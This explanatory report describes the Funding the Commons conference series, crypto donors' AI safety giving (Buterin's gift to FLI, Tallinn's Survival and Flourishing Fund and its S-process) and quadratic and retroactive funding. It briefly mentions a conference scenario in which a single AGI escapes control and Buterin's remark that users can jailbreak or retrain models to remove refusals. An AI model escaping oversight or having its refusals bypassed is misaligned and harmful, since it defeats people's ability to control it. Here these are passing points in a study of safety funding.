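# Funding the Commons, Crypto Philanthropy and AI Safety Funding

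## What is Funding the Commons, and what has it done about AI?

Funding the Commons is a conference series on new ways to pay for public goods such as open-source software and scientific research. Protocol Labs, the company that created the IPFS file-sharing system and the Filecoin storage network, held the first event in November 2021. The series later added hackathons and month-long residencies for software developers. The audience comes largely from the blockchain world, with some academics, philanthropists and officials.

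People interested in AI safety, the technical and policy work to prevent serious harm from AI systems, tend to notice the series because of two of its speakers. Vitalik Buterin, a co-founder of the Ethereum blockchain, and Jaan Tallinn, a co-founder of Skype, are among the largest donors of crypto wealth to that work. AI safety includes AI alignment, which tries to make AI systems pursue what their developers or users intend. Since the community designs funding mechanisms and has hosted two big AI safety donors, an obvious guess is that it has used those mechanisms to distribute AI safety money. The conference programmes are a good place to start checking this.

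### Public goods and token treasuries

A public good is something that many people can use at once and that its maker cannot easily keep anyone from using, so markets tend to underfund it. For example, thousands of companies may save engineering time by building a small open-source library that converts dates between formats into their products. But each company gets the library whether or not it pays, so each has a reason to leave the paying to others. If they all do, a single volunteer ends up maintaining code that banks and hospitals rely on. Economists call this the free-rider problem. The Belfer Center's *Fostering a Digital Commons* treats open-source software as an example of this problem, describing it as critical infrastructure that almost everyone uses but that stays short of money.

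Governments use taxes to deal with free riding. Blockchain projects have something a little like a tax base in the protocol treasury, a pool of tokens held by the project and spent by its foundation or token holders. A project typically creates its tokens at launch and keeps some in reserve. If the network then becomes popular, the reserve can become very valuable without anyone donating. The project also has a selfish reason to pay for open-source code, because its network runs on code that no single firm owns. And token holders already vote on spending and write rules in software, so they can easily try unusual allocation formulas. Two they have tried are quadratic funding, a matching rule under which many small donors attract more matching money than a few large donors giving the same total, and retroactive funding, which pays for work after people can judge its results.

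A good method for allocating money does not raise any, though. Life Itself's *Thoughts on Public Goods Problems with special reference to Web3* separates the two problems and objects that people often assume good allocation will also bring in contributions. A treasury hides the difficulty of raising money as long as token prices hold up. In February 2026 the Ethereum Foundation's *Funding Coordination* blog still described a "usual cycle of funding scares" among teams that maintain widely used open-source tools.

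### From a workshop to a 16-floor festival

The Network Goods team at Protocol Labs ran the November 2021 workshop and followed it with a two-day virtual summit on 3–4 March 2022. Protocol Labs Research's *Funding the Commons* (2022) lists the summit's themes as open-source maintenance, incentives for risky research, markets for funding public goods at scale, and coordination on ambitious research projects. AI was not a listed theme, but Tallinn spoke, representing the Future of Life Institute and the Centre for the Study of Existential Risk, which both work on catastrophic risks, including those from AI. Allison Duettmann of the Foresight Institute, a San Francisco non-profit, and Tom Kalil, then of the philanthropic venture Schmidt Futures, also spoke, and both returned in later years. Before Ethereum's 2022 "merge", a major upgrade of the network, Buterin gave a talk on mechanisms for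 funding public goods, which Protocol Labs' *Vitalik Buterin on Funding Public Goods* transcribes.

AI catastrophe came up as a worry early on, although it was not on the programme. Notes on an early talk, Fission's *Ela Madej from 50y.com*, list artificial general intelligence (AGI, roughly AI that can do most of the intellectual work people do) as an existential risk, alongside brain-machine interfaces. The same notes trace the series' origins to "massive coordination problems" and a need for new governance structures. On that view, finding better ways to fund shared things is a way to prepare for dangerous technology. This position is coherent but very indirect, and it would justify a conference on almost any coordination problem.

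In 2023 the series became part of the Ethereum world. The sixth edition took place at the Sorbonne in Paris in July and the seventh in Berlin in September, accompanied by a hackathon and a developers' residency, and a Taipei event followed in December. At the Berkeley event in April 2024, people from technology, research and philanthropy discussed how to pay for open-source software, according to the Filecoin Foundation for the Decentralized Web's *Seeding Sustainable Growth for Public Goods in Tech* (2024). An event in Tokyo followed that July. The twelfth edition took place in the Internet Archive's building in San Francisco on 15–16 March 2025, and a smaller forum met in Berlin on 10–11 June. The fifteenth, which appears to be the most recent, was held across Frontier Tower, a 16-floor building in San Francisco, on 14–15 March 2026.

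### Who runs it and who pays

In its Berlin programme, Funding the Commons (2025) lists David Casey as chief executive and Beth McCarthy as a program director. Casey is an event producer who has worked in crypto for over a decade. Crypto Altruism's *Funding the Commons* (2024), a podcast interview with Casey, describes the series as a project that Protocol Labs incubated. Protocol Labs no longer runs it as an in-house research activity but still has close ties to it. The company supported the 2025 Berlin forum, its founder Juan Benet spoke in San Francisco that year, and it co-presented the 2026 festival and ran a hackathon there.

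Sponsors pay for most of Funding the Commons' events. Its application to the third retroactive funding round of Optimism, an Ethereum-based network that rewards past contributions from its treasury, lists $202,945 in sponsorship for conferences and a residency and $22,244 in ticket sales (Optimism, *Funding the Commons*), so about 90% of that income came from sponsors. About 400 people attended in Paris and 350 in Berlin, so if the ticket figure covers those two conferences, the average attendee paid around $30. The sponsorship deck that Funding the Commons (2024) prepared for Tokyo follows the same model. It offers one package at $40,000, three at $20,000, five at $10,000 and ten at $5,000, which would bring in $200,000 if all sold.

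Casey also approached the treasuries directly. In 2023 Funding the Commons asked Gitcoin, a platform best known for quadratic funding, for $160,000. It requested $60,000 for production costs and $100,000 from Gitcoin's matching pool, which holds sponsors' money for distribution through quadratic funding. Most commenters were enthusiastic, but one supporter objected to drawing on the matching pool because Gitcoin had only ever used that money for matching, and sponsors had given it on that understanding.

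Ordinary donors provide very little of the organisation's funding. According to its Gitcoin page, *Funding the Commons*, it had raised $1,562.59 from 148 people, plus $1,818.11 in matching funds. The matching more than doubled the donations, but the total was still less than the price of the cheapest sponsorship package in Tokyo.

### What the AI sessions were about

AI entered the programme gradually and then came to dominate it. The Tokyo deck describes the Berkeley event as having a "focus on open web and AI as commons", and lists "AI Alignment" on the planned Tokyo agenda alongside population decline and regional development. By March 2025, the Funding the Commons (2025) page for San Francisco opened with AI and offered a track called "AI Alignment & Safety as a Governance Challenge". One of the track's questions was how to fund alignment "without reinforcing corporate monopolies", which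 is an unusual first concern, since most people who fund alignment research worry about whether the research will work.

The sessions themselves give a better idea of the balance than the track names do. The San Francisco speaker list from Funding the Commons (2025), read together with its log of *Schedule changes* (2025), yields 44 sessions with a proper title, leaving out welcomes, office hours and slots still marked "TBC". Fifteen of the 44 have AI, AGI, machine learning or superintelligence in the title. A rough sorting of those fifteen looks like this:

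| Subject | Sessions | Examples |
|---|---|---|
| Catastrophic risk, by title | 2 | AI tools for navigating existential risk; screening for biological risks from machine learning |
| AI governance and public policy | 1 | Evan Miyazono and Tom Kalil |
| Whether AGI could be decentralised | 3 | A talk, a panel and a workshop with Foresight Institute speakers |
| Ownership, privacy, markets, ecology and other uses | 9 | User-owned AI; confidential machine learning; geospatial AI for climate |

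The risk sessions were short or thinly described. Max Langenkamp's talk on SecureDNA, a system for privacy-preserving screening, had a five-minute slot, according to Funding the Commons' *Max Langenkamp* page. Miyazono, who leads the non-profit Atlas Computing, shared the main stage with Kalil for *Ethical, Effective Governance and Public Policy for AI* (2025), for which the organisers listed the abstract as "TBC". Although the title refers to policy, safety very likely came up, because Miyazono works on human review and provable safety of advanced AI.

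The three sessions on decentralisation are the hardest to classify. In *Decentralized Scenarios Under Short AGI Timelines* (2025), Duettmann started from forecasts that put AGI as little as two to five years away. According to the abstract, most such forecasts end in one of two centralised ways: governments work closely with the AI labs or nationalise them, or a single AGI escapes control. Duettmann asked whether any decentralised outcome could work on the same timetable. The 30-minute panel *Decentralized AI* (2025) discussed what a good "multipolar" future would look like, with many AI systems and owners and none dominant. A workshop with the same title had participants work through geopolitics, the distribution of computing power and the automation of research. The sessions clearly dealt with catastrophic risk, but the remedy they discussed was a different distribution of power among AI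 systems and their owners. Somebody would still have to do the alignment work, because a world with many misaligned systems is not obviously safer than a world with one.

Other sessions were further from AI safety than their titles suggest. In *Collective Intelligence vs Superintelligence* (2025), the social scientist Seth Frey and the philosopher Chris Wray discussed increasing returns to scale and the chance that one AI-driven firm becomes a natural monopoly. The only session with "alignment" in its title was a "Human Tech Alignment Workshop" by a founder of a digital identity company. A panel on "Deep Funding" included Devansh Mehta of the Ethereum Foundation, whose focus Funding the Commons described later that year as using machine learning to allocate money between projects. Using AI to allocate public goods funding is different from using that funding to support AI safety, but the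 two are easy to confuse when both are called "AI and public goods".

The Berlin forum, three months later, had less AI on its programme. The organisers advertised "public-interest AI" alongside discussions of digital identity, financial inclusion and civic technology (Funding the Commons, 2025). The first day included an art performance, a talk on a Colombian musical tradition and a session on community-owned data centres. The second day included an hour-long panel called "AI & the Commons: Shared Risk, Shared Resource?". The listed speakers were Joshua Tan, a co-founder of the research group Metagov who also works on the Public AI project; the researcher Alistair Alexander; the artist Cezar Mocan; and Apolinário Passos, who headed machine learning for art at the AI platform Hugging Face. None of them came from an AI safety organisation.

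The 2026 festival had the most AI content and the most safety people. In an early version of the invitation, the hosts at Frontier Tower said they wanted to prototype the systems humanity needs "before superintelligence arrives". They contrasted stewardship with extraction, which they said leads to an "Intelligence Curse", in which a few owners capture the gains from AI and everyone else loses the power to shape their own lives. The final page, Frontier Tower's *Funding the Commons SF*, gives the main stage to AI-assisted funding, coordination and public AI infrastructure, meaning models and computing power that serve the public and not only the owners of the hardware. Each floor got its own budget on condition that the people in charge published how they had decided to spend it, and 20% of profits were to go to a community treasury controlled jointly by humans and AI.

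The fullest speaker list, on cryptoevents.global, has 39 names. Five of them work for organisations that do alignment or safety research: Ryan Kidd of MATS, which trains AI safety researchers; Paul Riechers of Simplex, which studies what goes on inside neural networks; Leo Gao of EleutherAI; Esben Kran of Apart Research; and Miyazono again. Adam Russell came from the US government's Center for AI Standards and Innovation. This is a real change from Berlin, but a list of speakers is weaker evidence than a list of talks, and the invitation that Funding the Commons circulated beforehand framed the whole event around funding, governance and coordination.

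Most of the AI content at the three events was about who owns AI, who can use it and how people make decisions together. A small minority was about alignment or catastrophic risk as such. The organisers could fairly argue that concentrated control of AI is also a serious harm, and that preventing it is AI safety under any broad definition. But a technical alignment group would not recognise this as its own work, and a donor who wanted to fund technical alignment would have found few speakers to discuss it with at these events before 2026.

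### Alumni, and the question of grants

The people involved in Funding the Commons may have mattered more than its panels. Miyazono, for example, went from designing ways to fund research to working directly on AI safety. According to the biography on the 2025 session page, Miyazono built the research grants and metascience team at Protocol Labs, then a venture studio for new coordination systems, and now runs Atlas Computing.

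David Dalrymple is the other person usually mentioned. People in the field credit him with the hypercert, a blockchain version of the impact certificate (a tradable claim on the credit, and any later reward, for a piece of charitable work), and say he later moved to ARIA, the UK's Advanced Research and Invention Agency, to work on AI safety. His link to the conferences is less well documented than Miyazono's, since neither the 2025 nor the 2026 San Francisco speaker list includes him. Two careers, only one of them well documented, are too few to show that the series sends people into AI safety. Both men also came from Protocol Labs, which hired people with wide interests in the first place.

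There is no evidence that Funding the Commons has made an AI safety grant. *Filecoin RetroPGF-1*, its application to Filecoin's first retroactive round, names a basic income fund for open-source developers and Akashic, a digital archive of refugees' stories. The organisation had good reason to mention whatever it had funded in that application. Its 2023 request to Gitcoin earmarked $25,000 for hackathon prizes and $70,000 for follow-on funding, both for projects that build public goods funding tools on Ethereum-compatible networks. If there is an exception, it is most likely a small award to a safety project at the 2026 festival, which advertised live quadratic funding rounds and a robotics hackathon with grants for participants.

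## Which crypto donors have paid for AI safety, and how do they choose whom to fund?

Almost all the known crypto money in AI safety came from a few rich individuals, not through conferences or protocol treasuries. Leaving aside the FTX Future Fund, which closed when the exchange behind it collapsed in 2022, the two most important donors are Buterin and Tallinn. Buterin made one enormous gift and let the recipient make every later decision, while Tallinn gives every year and has paid for an elaborate procedure for awarding grants based on other people's opinions.

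### Buterin's Shiba Inu tokens

In 2021 the creators of Shiba Inu, a dog-themed joke cryptocurrency, sent Buterin a huge number of tokens without asking. They wanted to advertise that he owned half the supply, according to CoinDesk's *Shiba Inu's shib created a $1 billion AI war chest* (2026). The tokens soon had a book value of over $1 billion, and Buterin hurried to get rid of them before the bubble burst. He sold what he could and gave $50 million to GiveWell, which recommends global health charities. He then gave half of the remaining tokens to CryptoRelief, which paid for medical infrastructure in India, and half to the Future of Life Institute (FLI).

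*The little-known AI group that got $660 million* (Bordelon, 2024) reports that FLI's spokesperson valued the gift at $665.8 million. That is a nominal value, and nobody could have counted on selling so many tokens at the quoted price. Buterin expected FLI to get $10–25 million because so little money was trading in Shiba Inu, but by his account it got roughly $500 million. The tax filings in ProPublica's *Future Of Life Institute* fit his account fairly well. They show that FLI lost $123.6 million on asset sales in 2021, which would bring the nominal value down to about $542 million.

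The donor's low estimate of the gift's value may explain why he set no conditions. FLI was a small charity, with $2.4 million at the start of that year, and a donor has much less reason to negotiate terms when he thinks he is giving $20 million than when he knows he is giving $500 million.

### Where the money went

The best-known use of the gift is a $25 million programme of grants and fellowships for research on existential risk, which the Future of Life Institute (FLI) announced in 2021. FLI also treats part of the gift as an endowment. But its balance sheet is a poor guide to how much is left, because its net assets fell from $537 million at the end of 2021 to under $12 million a year later. For 2022, it reported a $150.8 million loss on investments and $372.7 million in grants to other charities.

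The largest of those grants, $162.6 million, set up the Lightcone Foundation, according to Kindora's *Future of Life Institute*, a database entry built from tax filings. (The foundation is separate from Lightcone Infrastructure, which runs the online forum LessWrong.) Another $25 million set up the Future of Life Foundation, which starts new organisations. The Lightcone Foundation's 2022 filing, which the website Siviq reproduces, lists four directors: Max Tegmark, Anthony Aguirre, Mihaela Chita-Tegmark and Tallinn. All four also sat on FLI's board, so much the same people controlled the money after the grant.

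That leaves about $185 million of the 2022 grants. FLI told Bordelon that the "vast majority" of the gift had gone to a donor-advised fund (an account at another charity from which the donor recommends grants) and to non-profits that mainly manage assets. That probably includes most of the $185 million.

The Lightcone Foundation now pays for much of the Future of Life Institute's (FLI's) work. FLI spent about $17 million in 2024. An older version of its *Finances* page puts that year's income from individual and new donors at $85,000, but its tax filing lists $21.14 million in contributions. The difference is almost exactly the $21.05 million grant to FLI listed in Kindora's *Lightcone Foundation*. So over 99% of FLI's donations in 2024 were, in effect, money from Buterin's 2021 gift returning to FLI through the foundation.

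Spending then rose steeply. The Future of Life Institute's current *Finances* page lists audited spending of $46.2 million for 2025, of which $26.7 million was grants to other charities. FLI's staff and board choose grantees through fellowships, calls for proposals and direct grants. Besides AI work, past grants have paid for research on nuclear war, a biodiversity project and tools for judging the news.

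### Buterin's quarrel with FLI

In March 2026, Buterin wrote on X that he was unhappy with FLI. He said it had originally shown him a plan covering all the major existential risks, along with work on peace and on improving public reasoning, but had since turned to "cultural and political action as a primary method". He had raised this with FLI several times in private.

Buterin also questions whether FLI's politics would work. FLI's approach to biological risk relies on building refusals into AI models and DNA synthesis machines, which he called "very fragile", since users can jailbreak or retrain a model. He thinks people who notice this fragility will want to ban open-source AI, and then to help one trusted company dominate the world. He also pointed out that governments usually exempt their national security agencies from restrictions on dangerous technology, even though those agencies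 can be a source of the danger. But he praised FLI's recent declaration on "pro-human" AI and its research on avoiding concentrations of power.

According to Buterin, FLI defends its approach by arguing that AGI is coming quickly and somebody has to counter the big AI companies' lobbying budgets. An FLI spokesperson told Bordelon in 2024 that its efforts "pale in comparison" to what large technology companies spend against regulation. Tallinn seems to agree with FLI. He said in late 2023 that he had supported safety research for a decade, that the research was "not going to be there in time", and that he would now concentrate on regulation and lobbying. The two donors therefore disagree about basic strategy. Only Tallinn sits on FLI's board, and FLI says Buterin has no formal or informal role in its decisions.

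FLI's spending on media and outreach roughly tripled, from about $1.9 million in 2024 to $5.8 million in 2025, which supports Buterin's claim of a pivot. But it barely changed as a share of the budget. FLI also did a small amount of political work before the quarrel. Its 2021 filing, summarised in Intellispect's *Future Of Life Institute*, includes a $120,000 grant for advocacy around the EU's AI Act. It is hard to tell much more from the accounts, because a grant to another charity may pay for research or for a campaign.

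### Two gifts to MIRI

The Machine Intelligence Research Institute (MIRI), a Berkeley non-profit and one of the oldest AI alignment groups, received two large crypto gifts in the same year. An anonymous cryptocurrency investor gave 3,001 MKR, the voting tokens of a lending project called MakerDAO, which MIRI sold for $15.6 million. The donor allowed MIRI to spend up to $2.5 million a year from 2021 to 2024 and the remaining $5.6 million in 2025. Vitalik Buterin gave 1,050 ETH, Ethereum's currency, then worth $4.4 million. According to MIRI's *Our all-time largest donation, and major crypto support from Vitalik Buterin*, these were its largest and third-largest contributions at the time. The second-largest was a grant of about $7.7 million from Open Philanthropy, a foundation whose money comes mainly from Facebook.

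The MKR donor's schedule seems sensible. Crypto wealth comes in large, irregular amounts, and a research group that doubles its staff in a boom year may have to lay off the new hires two years later. Selling the tokens at once and spreading the spending over five years gave MIRI a fairly steady income.

### How far is Tallinn's money crypto money?

Tallinn made his first fortune from Skype, but by 2020 he told Kahn that he kept most of his personal wealth in cryptocurrency (Kahn, 2020, *He's worried A.I. may destroy humanity*). He donated 350 ETH and 50 bitcoins to Faculty, a London AI company, for safety research. He said he gave coins instead of cash because he would have owed capital gains tax if he had sold them first, and so had less to give.

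He also invested early in DeepMind and later in Anthropic, two of the leading AI developers. Anthropic's value has grown enormously since its founding in 2021, so AI shares may now make up more of his wealth than crypto does, and "crypto donor" may no longer describe him well. His investments also mean that one of the main funders of AI safety profits when AI companies do well. Some may see this as a conflict of interest, and others as a convenient hedge, because he has more money to give to safety as AI becomes more dangerous.

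*Jaan Tallinn's Philanthropic Pledge*, made in 2020, tied the size of his commitment for 2020 to 2024 to the price of ETH. For 2024 he owed 20,000 times the year's lowest price of $2,100, or $42 million. He reported on LessWrong (Jaan, 2025) that he had made $51 million in grants to final recipients and spent another $2 million on administration and software. Using the year's lowest price protected him from promising more than he could afford after a crash, but it also meant that nobody could know the size of the commitment until the year was over.

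The pledge has ended, but Tallinn still gives. When a commenter asked whether he had an endgame for his donations, he replied that he had "no plan" because he is so uncertain about when powerful AI will arrive.

### The S-process, step by step

Much of Tallinn's giving goes through the Survival and Flourishing Fund (SFF). Its grant rounds grew from $2 million in late 2019 to about $35 million in 2025 and add up to roughly $146 million, based on the totals in the fund's *SFF Grant & Application Announcements*. SFF divides the money using what it calls the S-process, where "S" stands for simulation.

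An applicant to the Survival and Flourishing Fund (SFF) first needs a Speculation Grant. A "Speculator", someone whom Tallinn or an SFF adviser trusts, can approve this early grant alone, and the money usually arrives within a month. The grant also guarantees the applicant a place in the main evaluation. According to SFF, over 95% of the applications evaluated in past rounds had one, so in practice the Speculators decide which applications reach the main evaluation.

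A panel of evaluators, the Recommenders, then reads the applications. Each Recommender draws a marginal utility function for each applicant instead of voting or giving a score. This curve shows how valuable the next dollar would be, given what the applicant already has. A group that badly needs its first $100,000 but could do little with a second would get a curve that starts high and drops fast. The Recommenders discuss the applications for some months and revise their curves as they go.

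Software then simulates the Recommenders taking turns to spend their budgets, a little at a time. On each turn, a Recommender gives to the applicant with the highest marginal value on that Recommender's curves, taking into account what the others have already given.

Suppose there are two Recommenders and two applicants, A and B. Recommender 1 has $80,000 and values the next dollar to A at 10 − a/10 and the next dollar to B at 6 − b/10, where a and b are the applicants' total funding in thousands of dollars. Recommender 2 has $30,000 and wants only B. They take equal turns:

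1. Recommender 1 starts with A, because 10 is more than 6. Recommender 2 gives to B. After $30,000 each, Recommender 2 has nothing left, and A and B both have $30,000.
2. For Recommender 1, another dollar is now worth 7 at A and only 3 at B, so the money keeps going to A until A has $70,000. At that point both are worth 3.
3. Recommender 1 has $10,000 left and splits it evenly, which keeps the two values equal. A ends with $75,000 and B with $35,000, and the next dollar to either would be worth 2.5.

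Recommender 2 had less influence than it seems. With only Recommender 1 involved, A would have received $60,000 and B $20,000. Recommender 2 gave B $30,000, but B's total rose by only $15,000, because Recommender 1 saw that B was getting money and moved $15,000 to A. A received $75,000 even though Recommender 2 saw no value in funding it, whereas a committee that needed both to agree would have given it nothing.

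In a real round, Tallinn draws his own curves showing how much he values deferring to each Recommender with the next dollar. These curves, rather than fixed, equal budgets, determine how much money each Recommender directs, though he can adjust the final amounts. Survival and Flourishing Fund's *Further Funding Opportunities Based on the SFF-2025 S-Process Round* (2025) uses the same curves to calculate how an extra $5 million or $15 million would have been divided, as a guide for other donors. With the extra $15 million, the AI evaluation group METR would have received another $1.21 million.

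Since 2025, applicants have also been able to take some of the money as a matching pledge, which Tallinn pays only if other donors give too. Applicants pick the matching rate. The Centre for the Governance of AI, a research group, chose to receive 25 cents for each dollar from other donors, so it had to raise about $2.8 million to collect its full $696,000. The algorithm favours applicants who accept pledges because it counts the outside money they would bring in.

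### One group's enthusiasm can be enough

In 2025 twelve Recommenders worked in three tracks: six in the Main Track, three in a Freedom Track concerned with concentrated authority, and three in a Fairness Track concerned with people whom AI might leave behind. The software added an artificial thirteenth, which averaged everyone's curves. Together they recommended $34.33 million. These five results, from Survival and Flourishing Fund's *SFF-2025 S-Process Recommendations Announcement* (2025), differ a lot in where the support came from:

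| Organisation | Main | Freedom | Fairness | Averaged Recommender | Total |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| MIRI | $46,000 | $1,561,000 | $0 | $0 | $1,607,000 |
| PIBBSS (alignment research and training) | $12,000 | $1,002,000 | $0 | $0 | $1,014,000 |
| SecureDNA (screening of DNA orders) | $1,423,000 | $77,000 | $0 | $0 | $1,500,000 |
| AI & Democracy Foundation | $0 | $0 | $195,000 | $0 | $195,000 |
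| FAR AI (technical safety research) | $63,000 | $10,000 | $170,000 | $676,000 | $919,000 |

The three people in the Freedom Track accounted for 97% of MIRI's recommended funding, and the averaged Recommender gave it nothing. SFF says the process favours applicants whom at least one Recommender is excited about. FAR AI, by contrast, got most of its money from the averaged Recommender. But the averaged Recommender directed only $3.58 million in total, so applicants gained much less from broad, mild approval than from one person's strong support.

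MIRI is a slightly unfair example because two of the six Main Track Recommenders, Malo Bourgon and Nate Soares, run it and presumably did not evaluate it. That would have lowered its Main Track figure. The Freedom Track's support was also worth less in cash than it looks. Apart from a $215,000 Speculation Grant, all of MIRI's money was a matching pledge, so MIRI had to raise $1,392,000 from other donors by the end of 2025. PIBBSS shows the same pattern without the obvious conflict of interest.

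Tallinn's weighting seems to have mattered at least as much as anyone's curves. The three Freedom Track Recommenders directed $13.99 million, almost eight times the $1.8 million that the three Fairness Track Recommenders directed. SFF had expected the Freedom Track to direct $2–4 million.

For 2026, SFF planned to distribute $20–40 million, including $2–4 million each for climate change, animal welfare and human self-enhancement. It expected to announce the main results in September and the others by the end of November, but the latest published recommendations still appear to be from the 2025 round.

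### Is the process too opaque?

An applicant who gets $46,000 from one track and nothing from another learns very little about why. Three of the twelve Recommenders in 2025 were anonymous. Each grant results from a dozen sets of curves, a weighting and some final adjustments, so no single evaluator has to defend it. When Tallinn announced his pledge, a commenter asked for a worked example of the S-process so that outsiders could give feedback, and suggested paying people to find flaws in it.

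SFF's rules partly address this complaint. Recommenders may publish their own inputs if they protect the anonymity of others, and they can publicly disown a grant. At least two did so in 2025 over Ovelle Bio, a biotechnology company, which still received $667,000. Tallinn also remains responsible for the grants, since he is free to ignore the algorithm's output and fund whatever he likes. But the published numbers only show which group wanted a grant, and the complaint seems right that the reasons stay private unless a Recommender decides to share them.

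### Crypto's share of AI safety philanthropy

FLI's spending and the SFF round total about $81 million for 2025. This is an upper estimate of what the two contributed to AI safety, because both also fund other causes and some of Tallinn's matching pledges may go unclaimed.

The total for the whole field is much less certain. The largest donor outside crypto is Open Philanthropy, now called Coefficient Giving. If non-crypto donors together gave $150 million, the crypto-linked share would be about 35%; if they gave $300 million, it would be about 21%. Those two totals are guesses at a plausible range, so the share can only be estimated as between about a fifth and a third. If Tallinn's money is counted as coming from Skype and AI rather than crypto, only FLI's $46 million is left, and the range falls to 12–20%.

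Crypto donors' share of AI safety funding is probably shrinking, because AI companies have started to spend heavily. Early in 2026 Anthropic gave $20 million to Public First Action, which campaigns for AI safety and transparency, according to Axios' *AI influence network takes shape as cash piles up* (2026). This was political spending rather than charity in the usual sense, but it was more than half the size of SFF's 2025 round.

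## Have quadratic and retroactive funding been used for AI safety grants?

People have tried both quadratic and retroactive funding for AI safety, but only on a small scale. The largest trial with a known budget gave away $200,000, and only part of that could have gone to AI safety. There is no sign that Buterin or Tallinn has distributed a large AI safety gift through quadratic funding, although Buterin helped invent it.

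### How quadratic funding works

Buterin, Hitzig and Weyl (2018), in *A Flexible Design for Funding Public Goods*, proposed the method for a sponsor who wants to support public goods but doesn't know which ones to choose. Donors give to the projects they like, and the sponsor adds a match to each. To find a project's match, take the square root of every donation, add up the roots, square the total and subtract the donations:

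match = (√c₁ + √c₂ + … + √cₙ)² − (c₁ + c₂ + … + cₙ)

Here c₁ to cₙ are the individual donations. The matches usually add up to more than the sponsor's matching pool, so Gitcoin scales them all down by the same factor (Miller, Weyl and Kanich, 2025, *Fair Decisions through Plurality*).

Suppose two projects, A and B, have each raised $100, and the pool is $900:

| Project | Donations | Sum of roots | Unscaled match | Share of the pool |
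|---|---|---|---|---|
| A | 25 of $4 | 50 | 2,500 − 100 = $2,400 | $800 |
| B | 4 of $25 | 20 | 400 − 100 = $300 | $100 |

A gets eight times as much as B because more people gave to it. A project with only one donor would get no match.

The square roots cancel out free riding. If one of A's donors gives an extra cent, A's total goes up by about 25 cents before scaling. So the donor should give the cent if another 25 cents for A is worth at least one cent to them. If all 25 donors benefit equally, this is true exactly when the 25 cents is worth at least 25 cents to the group. Without matching, the donor's cent would buy only a cent's worth of work, and most of the benefit would go to other people. Buterin and colleagues prove that, in general, each donor gives until the value they get from another dollar of funding equals the square root of their contribution divided by the sum of all the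 donors' square roots. Those fractions add up to one, so funding stops when another dollar is worth one dollar to all the donors combined.

A limited matching pool weakens this. In the example, the sponsor can pay only a third of the unscaled matches. At that rate, according to Buterin and colleagues, a project with many donors stops growing when another dollar would still be worth about $3 to them. The project is still underfunded, but much less than it would be with no match.

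The proof also assumes that donors care only about their own benefit, but most people who give to AI safety presumably want to protect everyone, including people who will never donate. Miller and colleagues prove that quadratic funding overfunds projects when donors care about each other. In their example, one project benefits two people and another benefits only one, but a crowd of sympathisers donates on that one person's behalf. As the crowd grows, the whole pool goes to the less useful project. The theoretical case for quadratic funding is therefore weakest for altruistic giving, which provides most of the funding for AI safety organisations.

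### Fake donors and friendly ones

The proof also assumes that the sponsor can tell donors apart. Suppose B's four donors carry out a Sybil attack by posing as 25 people giving $4 each. B's unscaled match rises to $2,400, the same as A's, and each project gets $450. B's donors have moved $350 from A to B without spending more than before.

*Concave is the New Linear* (2026) estimates how much an attacker gains by splitting tokens among many wallets in quadratic voting, which counts votes using the same square roots as quadratic funding. At Uniswap, a crypto exchange governed by its token holders, an attacker could match the honest voters with about $75,000 of tokens split this way. The same tokens in one wallet would give the attacker 0.38% of the power needed. Raising the cost of each wallet helps, but quadrupling it only halves the attacker's votes per dollar.

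Real voters can also raise their projects' scores by cooperating, which identity checks can't detect. *Evaluating Voting Design Vulnerabilities for Retroactive Funding* (2025) describes two voters who each favour a different project and have 100 tokens each. If each voter spends all their tokens on their own favourite, each project scores √100, or 10. If both voters split their tokens evenly between the two projects, each project scores 2 × √50, or about 14.

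Gitcoin now relies on software that flags probable fake accounts and on a modified formula that reduces the match when a project's donors are closely connected. In 2025 it distributed $600,000 of matching money among 235 open-source projects, according to Gitcoin's *GG23 OSS Program Quadratic Funding Results*. The 9,991 donors gave $95,278, so the average donor gave less than $10 and directed about $60 of matching money. Being able to direct so much more than they give attracts both small donors and cheats.

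### Paying after the work is done

Retroactive funding addresses a different problem, which is that a funder has to guess from a proposal whether the project will work. The funder can instead wait and pay for successes, but then somebody else has to cover the costs in the meantime. Impact certificates are meant to attract people willing to do that.

Manifund, a charity that runs an online funding platform, gives an example involving the Long-Term Future Fund, which makes grants to reduce catastrophic risks, especially from AI. Suppose the fund is willing to pay $20,000 towards an AI safety conference that it thinks has a 50% chance of going well. An investor pays the organisers $20,000 instead and receives the impact certificate. If the conference goes well, the fund buys the certificate for $40,000, because a success is worth twice as much as a 50% chance of one. If it goes badly, the investor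 gets nothing.

An investor who agrees with the fund about the odds will break even on average. But an investor who correctly estimates a 75% chance of success can expect $30,000 back, so the system rewards investors who know more than the funder. On Manifund, investors can donate their winnings to any cause but can't keep them.

Buyers need to know exactly what a certificate covers, or a project could sell the same credit twice. The Hypercerts Foundation (2023) defines a hypercert by six fields: who did the work, what they did, when they did it, which effects the certificate covers, when those effects occur and what rights the owner gets. The definition omits the size of the effect so that several evaluators can judge it and disagree. A certificate might record that a team wrote a test for deceptive AI in 2023, but not how much the test improved safety.

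The hypercerts team also suggested using hypercerts to fund AI safety. *Funding for Impact, Not Intention* describes a hypothetical $2 million prize pool for finished AI safety papers and software. The funder would spend 5–10% of the pool on evaluators and the rest on buying fractions of hypercerts. There is no sign that a funder took up the idea.

### The discussion at Zuzalu

In the spring of 2023 Buterin and his friends ran Zuzalu, a two-month "pop-up city" for people interested in crypto, biotechnology and AI. Seed Club Ventures' *AI x Crypto Summit at Zuzalu* (2023) describes a four-day summit there in May where Buterin and Tallinn spoke. About twenty crypto developers, investors and AI researchers also held a smaller discussion about what crypto could do for AI alignment, probably at Zuzalu on or soon after 7 May. Nobody seems to have recorded the date, but several participants' names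 match the agenda for that day in Flashbots' *From Asimov’s Laws to Ethereum’s Protocol* (2023), and one participant mentioned a talk by the computer scientist Scott Aaronson, who is also on the agenda.

One participant proposed copying Zuzalu's Gitcoin funding round to pay for AI evaluations, which test what a model can do and how it behaves. Teams would issue hypercerts for their work. The community would then vote, either quadratically or with one vote each, and skilled evaluators would pick the promising teams. Another option was to set a target and reward whoever broke it.

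The group disagreed about whether a community could judge such work. Supporters argued that AI affects everybody, so many people would want a say, and that quadratic matching gives small donors a reason to take part. The person who proposed the Gitcoin round thought it would suit an early, exploratory phase, with experts taking over once people had a clearer idea of what they wanted. A researcher from the Hypercerts Foundation doubted that the community was the best judge at that stage. He said funders worried about AI often don't know what to support and prefer to rely on people they trust, as in the S-process. An AI safety researcher who had given and received money through the S-process thought it was a terrible model because it spread responsibility so thinly. She favoured paying for results, since it is much easier to see afterwards whether something worked.

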